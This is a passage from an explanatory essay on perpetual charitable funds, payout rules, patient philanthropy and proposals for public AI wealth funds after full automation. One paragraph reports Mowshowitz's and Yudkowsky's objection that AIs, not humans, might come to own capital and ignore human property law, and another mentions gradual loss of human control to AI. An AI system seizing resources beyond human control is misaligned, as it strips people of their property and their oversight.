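That choice left the clergy of the time with less money than handouts would have. At 5%, a year's tax money bought about £710 of permanent income, so it took 20 years of grants before priests as a group received as much per year as handouts would have given them, and 40 years before they had received as much in total. The governors also started with parishes worth less than £10 a year and raised the limit to £20 only in 1747 and to £30 in 1788. A priest with £25 a year had to wait until 1788 to be considered, unless a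 private donor stepped in.

Suitable land was hard to find. The governors awarded about 74 grants a year, but parishes bought land with only about 43 of them. The corporation invested the other grants in securities and paid those parishes interest in the meantime. After 1730 it paid out noticeably less than it earned, and the gap was much larger than its running costs, so the fund grew faster than its tax income alone would have allowed.

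It invested mostly in government debt, which paid 5% in the 1710s, 4% from 1727 and eventually 3%. The exception came in 1720, when its treasurer exchanged government debt for South Sea Company shares during that year's bubble. By 1723 the shares were worth about half as much as the debt he had exchanged. Velde puts the loss at £13,500, or 14% of the portfolio. The governors rewarded the treasurer with a bonus and a promotion, but they supervised his successor closely and approved each purchase themselves.

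Queen Anne's Bounty lasted until 1948, when it merged into the body that now manages the Church of England's wealth. It saved the tax money but, unlike the Franklin and Holdeen funds, passed most of the returns on to the priests, so its wealth grew by steady additions and hardly compounded. The taxes were also fixed in money terms, and fell from about 0.3% of government revenue in 1714 to 0.08% by 1793.

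### The 5% rule for American foundations

American law now prevents a private foundation from compounding as Franklin's funds did. A private foundation is a charity that usually gets its money from one donor, family or company. The donor receives a tax deduction at once, but the public may wait decades for the benefit. Before 1969 the government could withdraw a charity's tax exemption if the charity accumulated income unreasonably. The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 77-74* (1977) cites the case of an organisation that did not qualify for tax exemption because its founders had created it only to save up income for 20 years and then give the money away.

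"Unreasonable" was hard to define, and a foundation that held shares paying no dividend had no income to accumulate. Congress therefore used the Tax Reform Act of 1969 to require foundations to pay out each year either their whole net income or a set percentage of their assets, whichever was greater. The income test became expensive during the inflation of the 1970s. If a bond pays 9% and prices rise by 8%, a foundation that spends all the interest is spending nine times its real return. Congress fixed the percentage at 5% in 1976 and dropped the income test in 1981.

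Some founders' instructions for their trusts conflicted with the law after their deaths. J. B. Finley had ordered his trust, run by a Pittsburgh bank, to save a quarter of its income until the principal reached $3 million. The bank had to go to court, before Judge Rahauser, over whether those instructions could stand. In another Pennsylvania case, *Whelan Estate*, a charity estimated that a small fund would need 30 to 40 years to grow to the $100,000 the will required. A new tax on foundations' investment income, then 4% and now 1.39%, slowed the fund's growth.

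The 5% applies to the average value of a foundation's investments over the year, and the foundation has until the end of the following year to pay. Grants to charities count towards it, and so do the reasonable costs of making those grants, spending on buildings and equipment for charitable work, and loans or investments made mainly for a charitable purpose. Fees for managing the investments do not count. A foundation that pays too little owes a tax of 30% of the shortfall, and 100% if it still fails to pay.

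If a foundation pays out exactly 5% each year, its real return determines whether its principal grows or shrinks. The table shows how $100 million would change over 50 years, assuming continuous compounding and ignoring the small tax on investment income.

| Real return | Principal after 50 years | Yearly payout by then | Wealth of an owner who spends nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $14 million | $0.7 million | $165 million |
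| 3% | $37 million | $1.8 million | $448 million |
| 5% | $100 million | $5 million | $1,218 million |
| 7% | $272 million | $13.6 million | $3,312 million |

In every row, the foundation ends with about 8% of what the owner who spends nothing has. Norway's parliament or a university could slow such a loss by deciding to spend less, but the trustees of a private foundation don't have that choice.

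Small foundations lose still more to their running costs. Nonprofit Issues' *Court Affirms Trial Court Decision Denying Termination of Charitable Trust* describes a Pennsylvania trust whose corporate trustee charged $18,500 a year, or about 28% of the trust's income. The cost of the tax return and the investment tax brought the total to more than a third. The charity it supported wanted to end the trust and take the money, but the courts refused because they did not consider the costs disproportionate.

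### Foundations that plan to close

Some donors prefer to spend the principal as well as the income. Thelin and Trollinger (2010), in *Forever is a Long Time*, trace this preference to John D. Rockefeller, who gave his General Education Board a limited life because, as he told his advisers, "Forever is a long, long time." In the 1990s the Markey Trust gave away $500 million and closed on schedule.

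The Gates Foundation is the largest example so far. In May 2025 it announced that it would spend about $200 billion over the next twenty years and close on 31 December 2045. It had previously planned to close twenty years after the deaths of its founders. Bill Gates said there were too many urgent problems for him to hold on to money that could help people now.

How much a closing date adds to yearly spending follows from the formula for repaying a loan. If a foundation has W dollars, earns a real return r and wants to spend the same amount each year for T years, it can spend

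W × r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−T))

At a 5% return, a foundation that closes after 20 years can spend 8% of its original value every year, compared with 5% if it lasts forever. If it closes after 50 years, it can spend only 5.5%, so a distant closing date makes little difference. Closing early raises annual spending by a much larger proportion when returns are low. At 2%, a foundation can spend 6.1% a year for 20 years or 2% a year forever.

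A closing date also limits how far the foundation can drift from what its founder wanted, since many of the people who knew the founder will still be there when it closes. Its share of wealth, however, falls to zero. If the grants save lives or prevent a disease from spreading, they may be worth far more than that share. But a foundation that closes in 2045 cannot respond to problems discovered later.

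### The case for giving later

The economist Philip Trammell, whose model of donors with different degrees of patience came up at the beginning, thinks that some donors should do the opposite. His case for "patient philanthropy" begins with the question of why investments earn anything at all. In the standard account, which also goes back to Ramsey, the real return has two parts:

r = δ + η × g

Here δ is the rate at which people discount the future simply because it is later, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. Suppose δ is 2%, g is 2% and η is 1.5, so r is 5%. If a donor waits a year, the gift grows by 5%, but the people it will help become 2% richer, so each dollar does them about 3% less good. The gift therefore does about 2% more good overall, a gain equal to δ. Returns include δ because investors are impatient,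 so a donor who cares as much about people in the next century as about people today benefits from waiting.

How much such a donor should spend each year also has a neat answer in the simplest case. Suppose that every doubling of the yearly budget does the same amount of good, which means that η is 1. A dollar saved for t years becomes e^(rt) dollars, but the donor discounts the good it does by e^(−δt). The donor has no reason to move money between years if spending x follows

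x(t) = x(0) × e^((r − δ)t)

This plan costs x(0)/δ in today's money. Setting that equal to the donor's wealth W gives x(0) = δ × W, so the payout rate should equal the donor's rate of impatience, δ, whatever the return. A donor with a δ of 0.2% would spend 0.2% of their wealth a year. The legal minimum of 5% would suit someone who thinks that people living 14 years from now matter half as much as people today.

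This result depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If it loses value faster, the best payout rate becomes r − (r − δ)/η. With a return (r) of 5% and an η of 2, even a donor with no impatience (δ = 0) should spend 2.5% a year, because later budgets will be so large that another dollar adds little to them. A patient donor should therefore spend almost nothing only if they also believe that very large sums will still do a lot of good, perhaps because a rare crisis will need them.

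A patient donor can also leave today's needs to less patient donors, as in Trammell's model. Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away, launched a Patient Philanthropy Fund in 2021. It invests donations until they can do the most good, which might be in decades or centuries. Such a fund has to avoid being a private foundation because of the 5% payout rule. The rule doesn't apply to American charities that raise money from the public, or to donor-advised funds, which are accounts at such charities from which donors recommend grants.

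### What waiting can cost

Gates's reason for closing his foundation is also an argument against Trammell. The benefits of a gift can keep growing after the money is spent. A child who survives malaria can work, raise a family and help others, and these benefits may grow faster than 5% a year. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Dead Billionaires Whose Foundations Are Thriving Today Can Thank Henry VIII* (2023) gives the example of climate change, where spending more now could greatly reduce the cost of solving the problem later. If that cost rises faster than the fund grows, waiting wastes money even for a perfectly patient donor. The best opportunities may also disappear as poor countries become richer and governments take over the cheapest health programmes.

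This is the strongest reply because it needs no assumption about human weakness, but it applies only to particular causes and times. It gives a patient donor a reason to spend when an unusually good opportunity appears, but not to spend 5% every year.

A second worry is that later trustees will change course. Franklin's managers stopped making the loans he had asked for, and even an explicit ban may not hold. The ABA Journal reported on land in Massachusetts that its owner left in the seventeenth century to support a local school, on the condition that it never be sold. More than three centuries later, the trustees agreed to sell it to the tenants for about $30 million, over the objections of parents who thought the price too low. A patient fund needs trustees who can change their minds, because it exists to meet needs its founders cannot foresee, but that freedom would also let them spend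 the money on themselves or on whatever cause is fashionable.

Governments and courts can also take a fund or redirect it, as happened to Ottoman waqfs and Holdeen's trusts. If there is a steady chance each year that the money will stop serving its purpose, a donor should add that chance to δ. At the 1.6% a year estimated for Ottoman cash waqfs, a perfectly patient donor in the simplest case should spend 1.6% of the fund a year, about a third of what American law requires of a private foundation. This assumes that the risk stays the same as the fund grows. If larger funds are more likely to be taken or redirected, as the fears about Holdeen's trusts suggest, the donor should spend faster as the money accumulates.

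## Who would own capital after full automation, and proposals for public funds

The share of wealth held by Trammell's patient donor grows slowly, partly because most people earn wages and can save some of them. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay from December 2025, Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ask who would own the world's wealth once machines could do every job. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think this was not true in the past but probably will be in the future.

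### Hammers and hands

Saving by the rich has tended to correct the inequality it creates. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so when the rich save and pay for more hammers, each hammer earns its owner less. Workers earn more, because labor is now scarce relative to tools.

How strong this correction is depends on what economists call the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, σ is 2. In a standard model where σ stays constant,

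capital income / wages is proportional to (capital per worker)^((σ − 1)/σ)

Suppose capital earns a third of all income and the amount of capital per worker doubles. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is 0.5, capital's share falls to 20%. If σ is 2, its share rises to 41%, and further doublings push it towards 100%. Piketty's argument that capital's share rises as capital accumulates needed a σ above 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found strong evidence against a σ above 1 for the United States.

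If robots could do any job, they would stay useful however many there were, so the share of income going to their owners would approach 100%. Wages could hold steady or even be very high, but they would be a negligible part of a much larger total.

### Who would end up with it

Capital is already much more concentrated than income. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything, American incomes score 0.42 before redistribution and wealth scores 0.75. The richest 1% of households own 54% of the publicly traded shares held by households, and the poorest half own 1%. The poorer half's wealth is often a house, which can't be used as capital in automated production.

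Trammell and Patel expect that after full automation, income inequality would settle at a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.95 if everyone paid the same tax rate, saved at the same rate, earned the same return and avoided sudden losses. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. They think inequality would keep rising from there, because some people would save more than others and the rich would earn more on their savings. Many of the fastest-growing companies are private and closed to small investors. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% today.

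Who ends up owning capital also depends on how people invest, and here the essay relies on the Kelly rule. Suppose an investor can bet repeatedly on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and she wins or loses whatever she stakes. Staking everything gives the highest average result, but she loses all her wealth the first time the coin lands tails. Under the Kelly rule, she stakes the share of her wealth that makes its logarithm grow fastest on average, which in this case is 20% on each bet. After 100 bets with 60 wins, she has about 7.5 times what she started with. If she had staked 5% each time, she would have 2.4 times as much as she started with, and if she had staked half, she would have lost 97%. If everyone saves at the same rate and can make the same investments, people who roughly follow the Kelly rule will almost certainly own almost everything in the end.

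Trammell and Patel conclude that after full automation, wealth will end up with those who start out richest, save the most, invest closest to the Kelly rule, and can bind themselves and their heirs to keep doing so. Today, heirs who squander a fortune can go back to work, and their children may do better. If wages were negligible, the family could never recover. Trammell and Patel therefore expect the rich to put more of their money into trusts that support their descendants but don't let them spend the principal quickly.

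They also expect foundations and charitable trusts to gain a larger share of wealth, especially those that commit to spending slowly. They think the 5% that American foundations must pay out each year would become "close to meaningless" because returns would probably be many times higher.

This is only partly right. Whatever the return, a foundation that pays out 5% a year would still fall behind an owner who spends nothing by 5% a year. But at higher returns, it would fall less far behind for the same amount of growth. At a 5% return, the owner who spends nothing needs 138 years to become a thousand times richer, and by then the foundation's wealth relative to that owner's has fallen to a thousandth of what it was. At a 50% return this takes 14 years, and the foundation's relative wealth only halves. The foundation would also gain on anyone who spends more than 5% of their wealth a year,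 which would be easy to do. A family that earns 50% and spends a fifth of its income spends 10% of its wealth every year.

Poor countries would have much the same problem as poor families. For decades, poor countries have grown faster than rich ones, on average, by importing equipment that makes their underused workers more productive. This strategy would fail once workers were no longer needed. Natural resources would not help much, at least for a long time, since they earn only about 5% of the world's income.

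### Whether ownership survives, and whether wages do

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but thinks Trammell and Patel's essay leaves the most doubtful premises unstated. These are that people remain the main owners of capital, stay in control of their decisions, and have their property respected forever, even if they own galaxies. He finds it funny that Trammell and Patel consider charitable trusts as future owners but not AIs. He also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on human property law to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card in crayon and waving it at the sea.

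The history of the waqf gives this objection some support, since governments that wanted sacred property badly enough took it over within a few generations. Trammell and Patel suggest that ordinary people might keep a say in the laws because, even when no longer needed for production, they could still do a great deal of damage, for example with engineered viruses. Jan Kulveit, who studies how people might gradually lose control to AI, replied that such weapons threaten people much more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. If the threat did work, the state would have a reason to want fewer people to be free. His reply seems convincing, and it leaves the essay without a good account of who would enforce a tax on the richest owners.

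Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, takes property rights for granted and doubts that labour's share would fall to zero. Investors add capital only if its return covers depreciation and also rewards them for waiting. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year, a figure Trammell and Patel also cite for AI chips, and savers want 3%, capital has to earn 33% a year, however many machines already exist. Otherwise investors stop adding to the total, and capital's share might settle at 60% or 70%. The rapid progress that makes robots good substitutes for workers also makes last year's robots obsolete, which raises the return capital has to earn.

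Obsolescence may be less of an obstacle than it looks from the 33% figure. Hardware loses value so quickly because better hardware keeps coming out, so the same savings buy more computing power each year. Still, Albrecht is right that easy substitution alone doesn't take wages to zero. If wages still made up 30% of all income, many people could live on them without spending their principal.

### Taxes and limits on spending

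Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a steeply progressive tax on capital, which has to be worldwide because a robot factory could be built anywhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and, when one raises its tax, sends all new investment to the other. The low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after most of a decade at a 5% return, but in less than a year at a 100% return.

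Albrecht thinks workers would end up paying this tax. If savers insist on 4% after tax and the government takes a fifth of the return, firms have to pay 5% for capital. They use less of it, so their workers produce and earn less. A worldwide tax would stop capital from moving abroad, but people could still spend their money instead of investing it.

Albrecht's argument assumes that savers earn only the minimum they will accept. In the world Trammell and Patel describe, returns stay above that minimum, so a government could tax some of the difference and people would still save. Trammell and Patel admit that the tax would slow growth. Albrecht's warning is more relevant to the decades before full automation, when most people would still depend on wages.

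Another economist, Tom Holden, prefers a tax on consumption. Trammell and Patel later added that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue shared equally, would not discourage saving. Capital would still eventually become completely concentrated, because people who save almost everything would pay almost no tax until they spent their savings.

They also want to tax large inheritances and top up small ones, perhaps with a bonus for every baby. People seem to care less about money for their heirs than about money for themselves, and roughly half of what they leave is money they didn't live long enough to spend. An inheritance tax should therefore discourage saving less than other taxes on capital do. Mowshowitz objects that the tax may not reach the very rich, because they may stop dying.

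To narrow the gap in returns, governments could help small investors pool their money. They might give banks more freedom in how they invest deposits, or make it easier for fast-growing companies to sell shares to the public. Trammell and Patel mention a 2025 proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom to merge the leading AI projects into a few publicly traded companies, which governments would regulate like utilities.

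Trammell and Patel's most unusual idea is to set a minimum or maximum rate at which a person may spend their wealth. A minimum rate would stop big savers' wealth from outgrowing everyone else's, as the 5% rule does for foundations. A maximum rate, like the 7% clause for university endowments, would stop other people from using up the assets that they and their heirs will have to live on. They find almost no precedent for applying such a limit to individuals, except that people can't draw their public pension while they are young.

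The two-owner formula implies that, with both limits in place and everyone earning the same return, the ratio between any two fortunes can change each year by no more than the difference between the maximum and the minimum. With limits of 3% and 5%, the ratio would take at least 35 years to double. If the limits were equal, everyone's share would stay the same.

Minimum or maximum spending rules would be difficult to enforce. Trammell and Patel expect some people to "spend" on things that are really investments, such as research. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could define spending well enough, and he fears that the richest owners would waste resources on a vast scale just to meet the minimum. A maximum would also fail if people could borrow against their future income, so the law would have to restrict such borrowing too.

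### Proposals for a public stake

All these remedies leave most capital in private hands. A public fund could instead own some of it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed one in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. His American Equity Fund, which never became law, would have taxed large companies at 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares, and private land at the same rate, payable in cash. Every adult citizen would have received a yearly distribution of cash and shares. People could have spent each distribution as they liked, but Altman wanted to stop them from borrowing against future ones or selling the right to them.

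On 6 April 2026 OpenAI suggested a Public Wealth Fund in a set of policy proposals, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) reported. According to The Decoder, the fund would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. A "stake" could mean shares that people own or only a right to some of the returns. In *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

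Altman has also offered the government 5% of OpenAI and asked other AI companies to do the same. If Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Nvidia and Meta agreed, the shares would be worth about $800 billion, according to The Fulcrum.

Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) would require companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI services, data centres, computing hardware or advanced robotics to issue new shares to the Treasury until the government owns 50% of each company. The president would appoint a seven-member commission from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, and the commission would vote those shares and choose directors. Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average value each year on direct payments and on services such as health care and housing. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*,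 his office estimates that this spending would start at more than $1,000 per person. The bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

President Donald Trump has also talked about giving the public "pieces" of AI companies. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that there was no legal mechanism for doing so. The Cato Institute, a think tank, counts 41 companies in which his administration has acquired stakes without asking Congress, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The government has spent about $30 billion on such deals but has no chief investment officer to manage them, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*.

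In Britain, Progress' *We squandered the North Sea oil windfall* proposes a permanent National AI Dividend Fund. The state would put in royalties, company stakes and other returns it earned when public data, money or infrastructure helped a business succeed. Its dividends would go into a savings account for each young person.

| Proposal and status | Source of the assets | Owner | Payout | What people get |
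|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Equity Fund, 2021, never adopted | Yearly 2.5% tax on large companies and private land | A public fund, which passes assets on to adults | Yearly, in cash and shares | Principal and income |
| Altman's 5% stakes, 2026, an offer | Gifts of shares from AI companies | The US government | See below | Proceeds of selling the principal |
| Sanders's bill, June 2026, not passed | One-time tax of half of each AI company, in new shares | The US Treasury | 5% of average value a year | Income only |
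| US government stakes, 2025–26, in place | Federal money and other support for companies | The US government | None set by law | Nothing directly |
| National AI Dividend Fund, a proposal | Returns on public assets and investments | The British public, through a fund | Dividends | Income, saved as personal principal |

Some proposals still have few details. Roll Call reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has mentioned "universal capital accounts" as one way to support people who lose their jobs for good. Such accounts would presumably hold principal in each person's name. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, has asked two ministries to study an AI fund inspired by Sanders's, according to Lowyat.NET's *PM: Govt Exploring AI Wealth Fund For Malaysians*, but his government has not decided who would pay for it or who would benefit. It is also unclear what the fund would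 own, because Malaysia, like most countries, can't simply tax the shares of American companies.

### Selling the shares or keeping them

Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, criticise Altman's 5% plan because the government would eventually use up the fund. They calculate that if the fund started with $800 billion in shares, sold a tenth of the original shares each year, and share prices rose by 10% a year, it would raise about $1.4 trillion in ten years and then be empty. They want a permanent fund like Norway's instead. With the same starting value and growth, a fund that paid out 5% a year would distribute about $540 billion in the first ten years and still own about $1.24 trillion. Its total payments would pass $1.4 trillion in the 21st year.

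Payouts from Sanders's fund may not force it to sell shares, so the 5% would be hard to pay. Sanders told reporters that the money would have to come from the companies' dividends and acknowledged that many AI companies make no profit. If dividends came to 1% of the fund's value, each person would get about $200 a year.

The bill has an unusual provision to protect the public's share: whenever a company issued more shares, it would have to give the fund an equal number for free. The fund could therefore spend every dividend and still own half of each company. Its share of total wealth could fall only if wealth outside those companies grew faster, for example because private shareholders reinvested their dividends in other industries. The free shares would in effect give the fund a permanent inflow, much as oil has given Norway's fund an inflow.

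For every $100 a company raised from new investors, existing private shareholders would lose $50 of value to the fund. AI companies need a lot of new money, so many would probably borrow more or grow more slowly.

A fund that may never have to sell its shares could also be stuck with one industry. The government paid $8.9 billion for its stake in the chipmaker Intel. The stake's value rose to as much as $61 billion, then fell to about $41 billion within weeks, according to Mint. Sanders's office says that if AI companies lose value, the companies would bear the losses, not the government. That is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for its shares. If the whole fund lost a third of its value and didn't recover, Congress would have a third less to spend. OpenAI's idea of investing in the wider economy fits the Kelly rule better.

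Ownership could also change how the government behaves. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) raises the objection that a state that profits from AI companies has a reason to weaken regulation and suppress competition. If Nvidia doubled in value, the public's stake would too, and the fund's managers might promote chip sales as eagerly as any private investor. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may want such a fund partly as insurance against regulation. Sanders's bill tries to prevent this conflict of interest by letting the fund's directors put workers and public safety ahead of profit, but everyone's payment would shrink whenever that choice reduced dividends.

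Giving people the shares outright would avoid some of these conflicts. Divided equally, $7 trillion comes to about $20,000 for each American. People who kept their shares and reinvested the dividends would keep pace with other investors. But those who sold their shares and spent the money would have nothing left and, in the scenario Trammell and Patel describe, no wages from which to save again. A public fund that keeps its shares in effect sets a maximum spending rate for the whole country. People who wanted to save more could still invest their yearly payments.

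Sanders's bill only authorises Congress to spend the 5%, so people would not be guaranteed payments. Legislators would decide each year how much to pay out and to whom, and they could cut the payments in a bad year, as Alaska has done.

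## What has kept perpetual funds going and what has ended them

The founder of a perpetual fund has to decide how far to trust the people who will run it later. Most funds fall somewhere between Sanders's bill, which would let Congress decide on every payout, and İskender's deed, which left the caretaker of his waqf very little to decide.

| Fund | Payout rule | Who can change it | Flexibility of purpose | Who watches the managers | Main way it has failed |
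|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway's oil fund | About 3% a year, on average | The Storting, by an ordinary budget vote | Any public spending | The Storting, the finance ministry and an advisory council | Has not failed so far, though the OECD projects overspending |
| University endowments | About 5% of an average of past values | The trustees | Wide, except where donors set limits | Mostly the trustees themselves | Deep cuts after market crashes |
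| Waqfs | All the income | Nobody, unless the deed allowed it | Almost none | A local judge | Obsolete terms and theft, then seizure by governments |
| Franklin's and Holdeen's trusts | Little or nothing until a distant date | Courts and legislatures | Narrow on paper, wider in practice | Trustees or city officials, and the courts | Unpaid loans (Franklin), court rulings (Holdeen) |
| American private foundations | At least 5% a year | Congress | As wide as the donor chose | The tax authorities, and the donor while alive | Drift from the donor's wishes |

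Many foundations have an upper limit on spending as well as the legal minimum. In *Pay It Forward?*, Galle (2016) puts the investments of American foundations and similar bodies at about $1 trillion. He blames their slow spending mostly on contracts in which donors restrict how fast the money can be spent.

Some families also set up perpetual trusts, which hold property for one generation of descendants after another. The rule against perpetuities, a common-law limit on how long an owner can leave the future ownership of property unsettled, used to prevent them. By 2005, 21 American states had made such trusts possible by abolishing the rule (Schanzenbach and Sitkoff, 2005, *Perpetuities or Tax*). Most scholars then thought a 1986 tax on transfers that skip a generation had started the trend, because it gave long-lasting trusts an advantage. If so, many of these trusts depend on a tax rule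 that Congress could change.

### Strict terms and loose terms

Most of these funds pay out roughly what they earn, and the ones that grew usually had new money coming in, such as oil revenue or gifts. Franklin's two funds did reinvest most of their income. They grew by about 2% a year after inflation over 200 years, even though each city spent about three quarters of its fund halfway through. The American economy grew faster, so both funds shrank relative to it.

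The funds differ most in how much discretion they give later managers. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer and researcher, argues that if the founder's terms are loose, people with other aims can easily take over the organisation, but if they are strict, it may keep following them long after they have stopped being useful.

The deed of Hürrem's soup kitchen in Jerusalem blocked a sensible appointment but didn't prevent payments to rich families. Norway has avoided both problems so far, although its parliament could abandon the spending rule at any time. How strict the rules are therefore matters less than whether anyone can see a breach and has a reason to object. Norwegians can check their government's spending each year by comparing two published percentages, whereas a poor person in Jerusalem could hardly audit the soup kitchen's list of beneficiaries.

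It also helps if a fund protects its principal but can change its purpose. Boston's managers kept Franklin's money invested but built a trade school when apprenticeships disappeared. Holdeen fixed the savings schedule for centuries, and the courts rejected it. Two examples are limited evidence, but waqfs support the same conclusion. Their caretakers struggled mostly with rules about how to use the property, not with the ban on consuming it.

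### Twelve thousand years at 2%

The economist Robin Hanson once claimed that people in the very distant future are "ridiculously easy to help via investment". In a passage quoted in *A Rational Altruist Punch in The Stomach*, he calculated that a 2% yearly return over 12,000 years would multiply a gift by a googol, or 10^100, even with only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the recipients would exist and get the money. (The return alone comes to about 10^103.) He asked how people who aren't eager to help so cheaply can claim to care about the distant future at all.

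Gwern replied that organisations don't last that long, citing an estimate that 99% of businesses and other organisations disappear within a century. At that rate, the chance of surviving 120 centuries is 0.01^120, or 10^−240. Hanson had allowed for a 1 in 1,000 risk only once, but a risk that recurs every year compounds just as interest does.

Losing 99% in a century corresponds to a steady failure rate h of about 4.6% a year:

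h = −ln(0.01) / 100 ≈ 0.046

If a fund starts with W₀ and grows at a rate g after its payouts, its expected value after t years is

W₀ × e^((g − h)t)

A fund's expected value shrinks when its failure rate exceeds its growth rate. With growth of 2% and a failure rate of 4.6%, it halves about every 27 years, and Hanson's googol becomes roughly 10^−137. Spending reduces growth further, so an endowment that earns 5% after inflation and pays out 5% has no growth left to offset any risk of failure.

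Even if growth is faster than the failure rate, most funds will eventually fail. Suppose a fund has a growth rate of 2% and a failure rate of 1% a year. After 500 years, its expected value is about 148 times its starting value, but it has only a 0.7% chance of still existing. The average is high because the few funds that survive have grown 22,000-fold. A donor who cares only about the average might accept this gamble, but people who live off the fund should not.

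Uncertainty about the annual failure rate helps Hanson's case. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 4.6% or 0.5%. At the average of the two, 2.55%, a fund would have about one chance in 100 billion of lasting 1,000 years. But if the true rate is 0.5%, its chance is 0.7%, so the overall chance is about 0.34%. Over very long periods, a fund's chance of surviving depends almost entirely on how likely the low rate is.

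Hanson's calculation has another weakness, even if the fund never fails. If the world economy also grows by 2% a year, the fund's share of wealth stays the same, and its googol dollars buy the same fraction of world output as the original gift did. If the economy stops growing long before the fund reaches a googol dollars, as physical limits suggest, the fund can't keep earning and reinvesting 2% a year.

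### Trammell's answer

Gwern's best evidence was historical. Muslims founded tens of thousands of waqfs to last forever, and very few are left. Gwern knew of no surviving institution among the endowed temples, hospitals and homes of the Greco-Roman world. Philip Trammell, who argues that some donors should save for centuries, made three objections.

He first suggested that many of the lost charities may not have been meant to be permanent. Gwern answered that donors paid for annual masses for their souls until the Second Coming, and that Islamic law did not allow a temporary waqf. Most of these institutions also ended without reaching a planned closing date. Gwern is clearly right about this, at least for religious endowments.

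Trammell's second objection is better. Suppose a region has a 0.5% chance each year of being overrun by a conqueror who takes every waqf. A waqf there has a 0.7% chance of lasting 1,000 years. If a billion-dollar waqf were split into a billion one-dollar waqfs and a conqueror came, they would all disappear together, and a historian who treated them as separate cases would put the chance of survival below one in a billion.

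Gwern replied that if a billion waqfs with separate managers and separate tasks all fail, that is still a valid observation about how durable waqfs are. He said correlation might widen the margin of error but would not change the percentage. Trammell agreed that the observation would be valid, but said it would also be compatible with a fairly low yearly risk.

Trammell is right about the statistics for waqfs that failed for a shared reason. If one decree closes a thousand waqfs, that is one observation about the risk of decrees, and an estimate from one observation has a very large margin of error. But if a caretaker steals the money or a borrower defaults, one waqf fails and others carry on, so each such case adds evidence.

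His third objection was that Gwern's argument works only if the risk grows with the size of the fund. If the risk stays constant and below the growth rate, waiting another year always raises the expected value. Gwern thinks the risk does grow, because large fortunes attract people who want to seize them. The Catholic Church owned about a quarter of England before the Crown took its property, and Buddhist monasteries in Japan became so powerful that the warlord Oda Nobunaga destroyed them. Trammell compared the seizure of church property with pogroms, whose victims were often poor. Gwern found the comparison weak because the poor have almost nothing to take.

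If the risk of failure rises as a fund grows, there is a limit to how large the fund should become. Suppose the failure rate starts at 0.5% a year and rises by half a percentage point each time the fund grows tenfold. A fund that grows by 2% a year would reach the limit after about 345 years, at a thousand times its original size. Only about 1.3% of funds would last that long. After that, each year of saving would lower the fund's expected value.

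Trammell also thought there had been too few deliberate attempts at very long-term trusts, mainly Franklin's and Holdeen's, to draw firm conclusions. Gwern thought there were more than enough examples if one counted the older institutions.

### Why the surviving funds mislead

If 10,000 identical funds each had a 2% chance of failing every year, about 25 would be left after 300 years. A historian who studied only those 25 would find careful trustees and sensible rules, although the funds that failed were run just as well and differed only in luck. Judging a whole group by its surviving members is called survivorship bias.

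Survivorship bias affects some of the best data on endowments. Avery and colleagues studied the 187 private colleges with the largest endowments per student, which excluded any college that had closed or spent its endowment. Their figures show how successful endowments behave, but are little help in estimating how likely a new endowment is to succeed.

Estimates of investment returns have the same problem. The belief that shares earn 7% a year over the long run comes largely from countries where markets stayed open and governments respected property. Investors in tsarist Russia and pre-communist Cuba suffered heavy losses. Gwern suggests that counting such losses would bring the expected return for the twentieth century closer to 2%. Franklin was lucky to have left his money to two cities in a country that became the richest in the world.

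A fund can also survive and still do badly. Gwern gives the example of Wellington R. Burt, whose American estate was held by trustees for almost a century. They paid out little and avoided any scandal or seizure, yet the estate's value fell from about $400 million in today's money to about $100 million. It lost roughly 1.5% a year while the American economy grew enormously.

### Following whole groups of funds

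A fairer test is to count how many of all the funds founded in one place and period have survived. Historians have come close to doing this for English charities, Ottoman cash waqfs and American colleges, although a college can outlive its endowment or never have one.

| Group | Survival | Approximate failure rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations in general, as cited by Gwern | 1% after a century | 4.6% |
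| Colleges in sixteen American states, counted by charter | 19% into the 1920s | 2% |
| Cash waqfs in Bursa, 1555–1823 | At least 19% for more than a century | 1.6% or less |
| American colleges that actually operated, 1800–1860 | 70% into the twentieth century | 0.6% |
| Charitable trusts in Kent, founded 1480–1660 | 91% over about 250 years | 0.04% |

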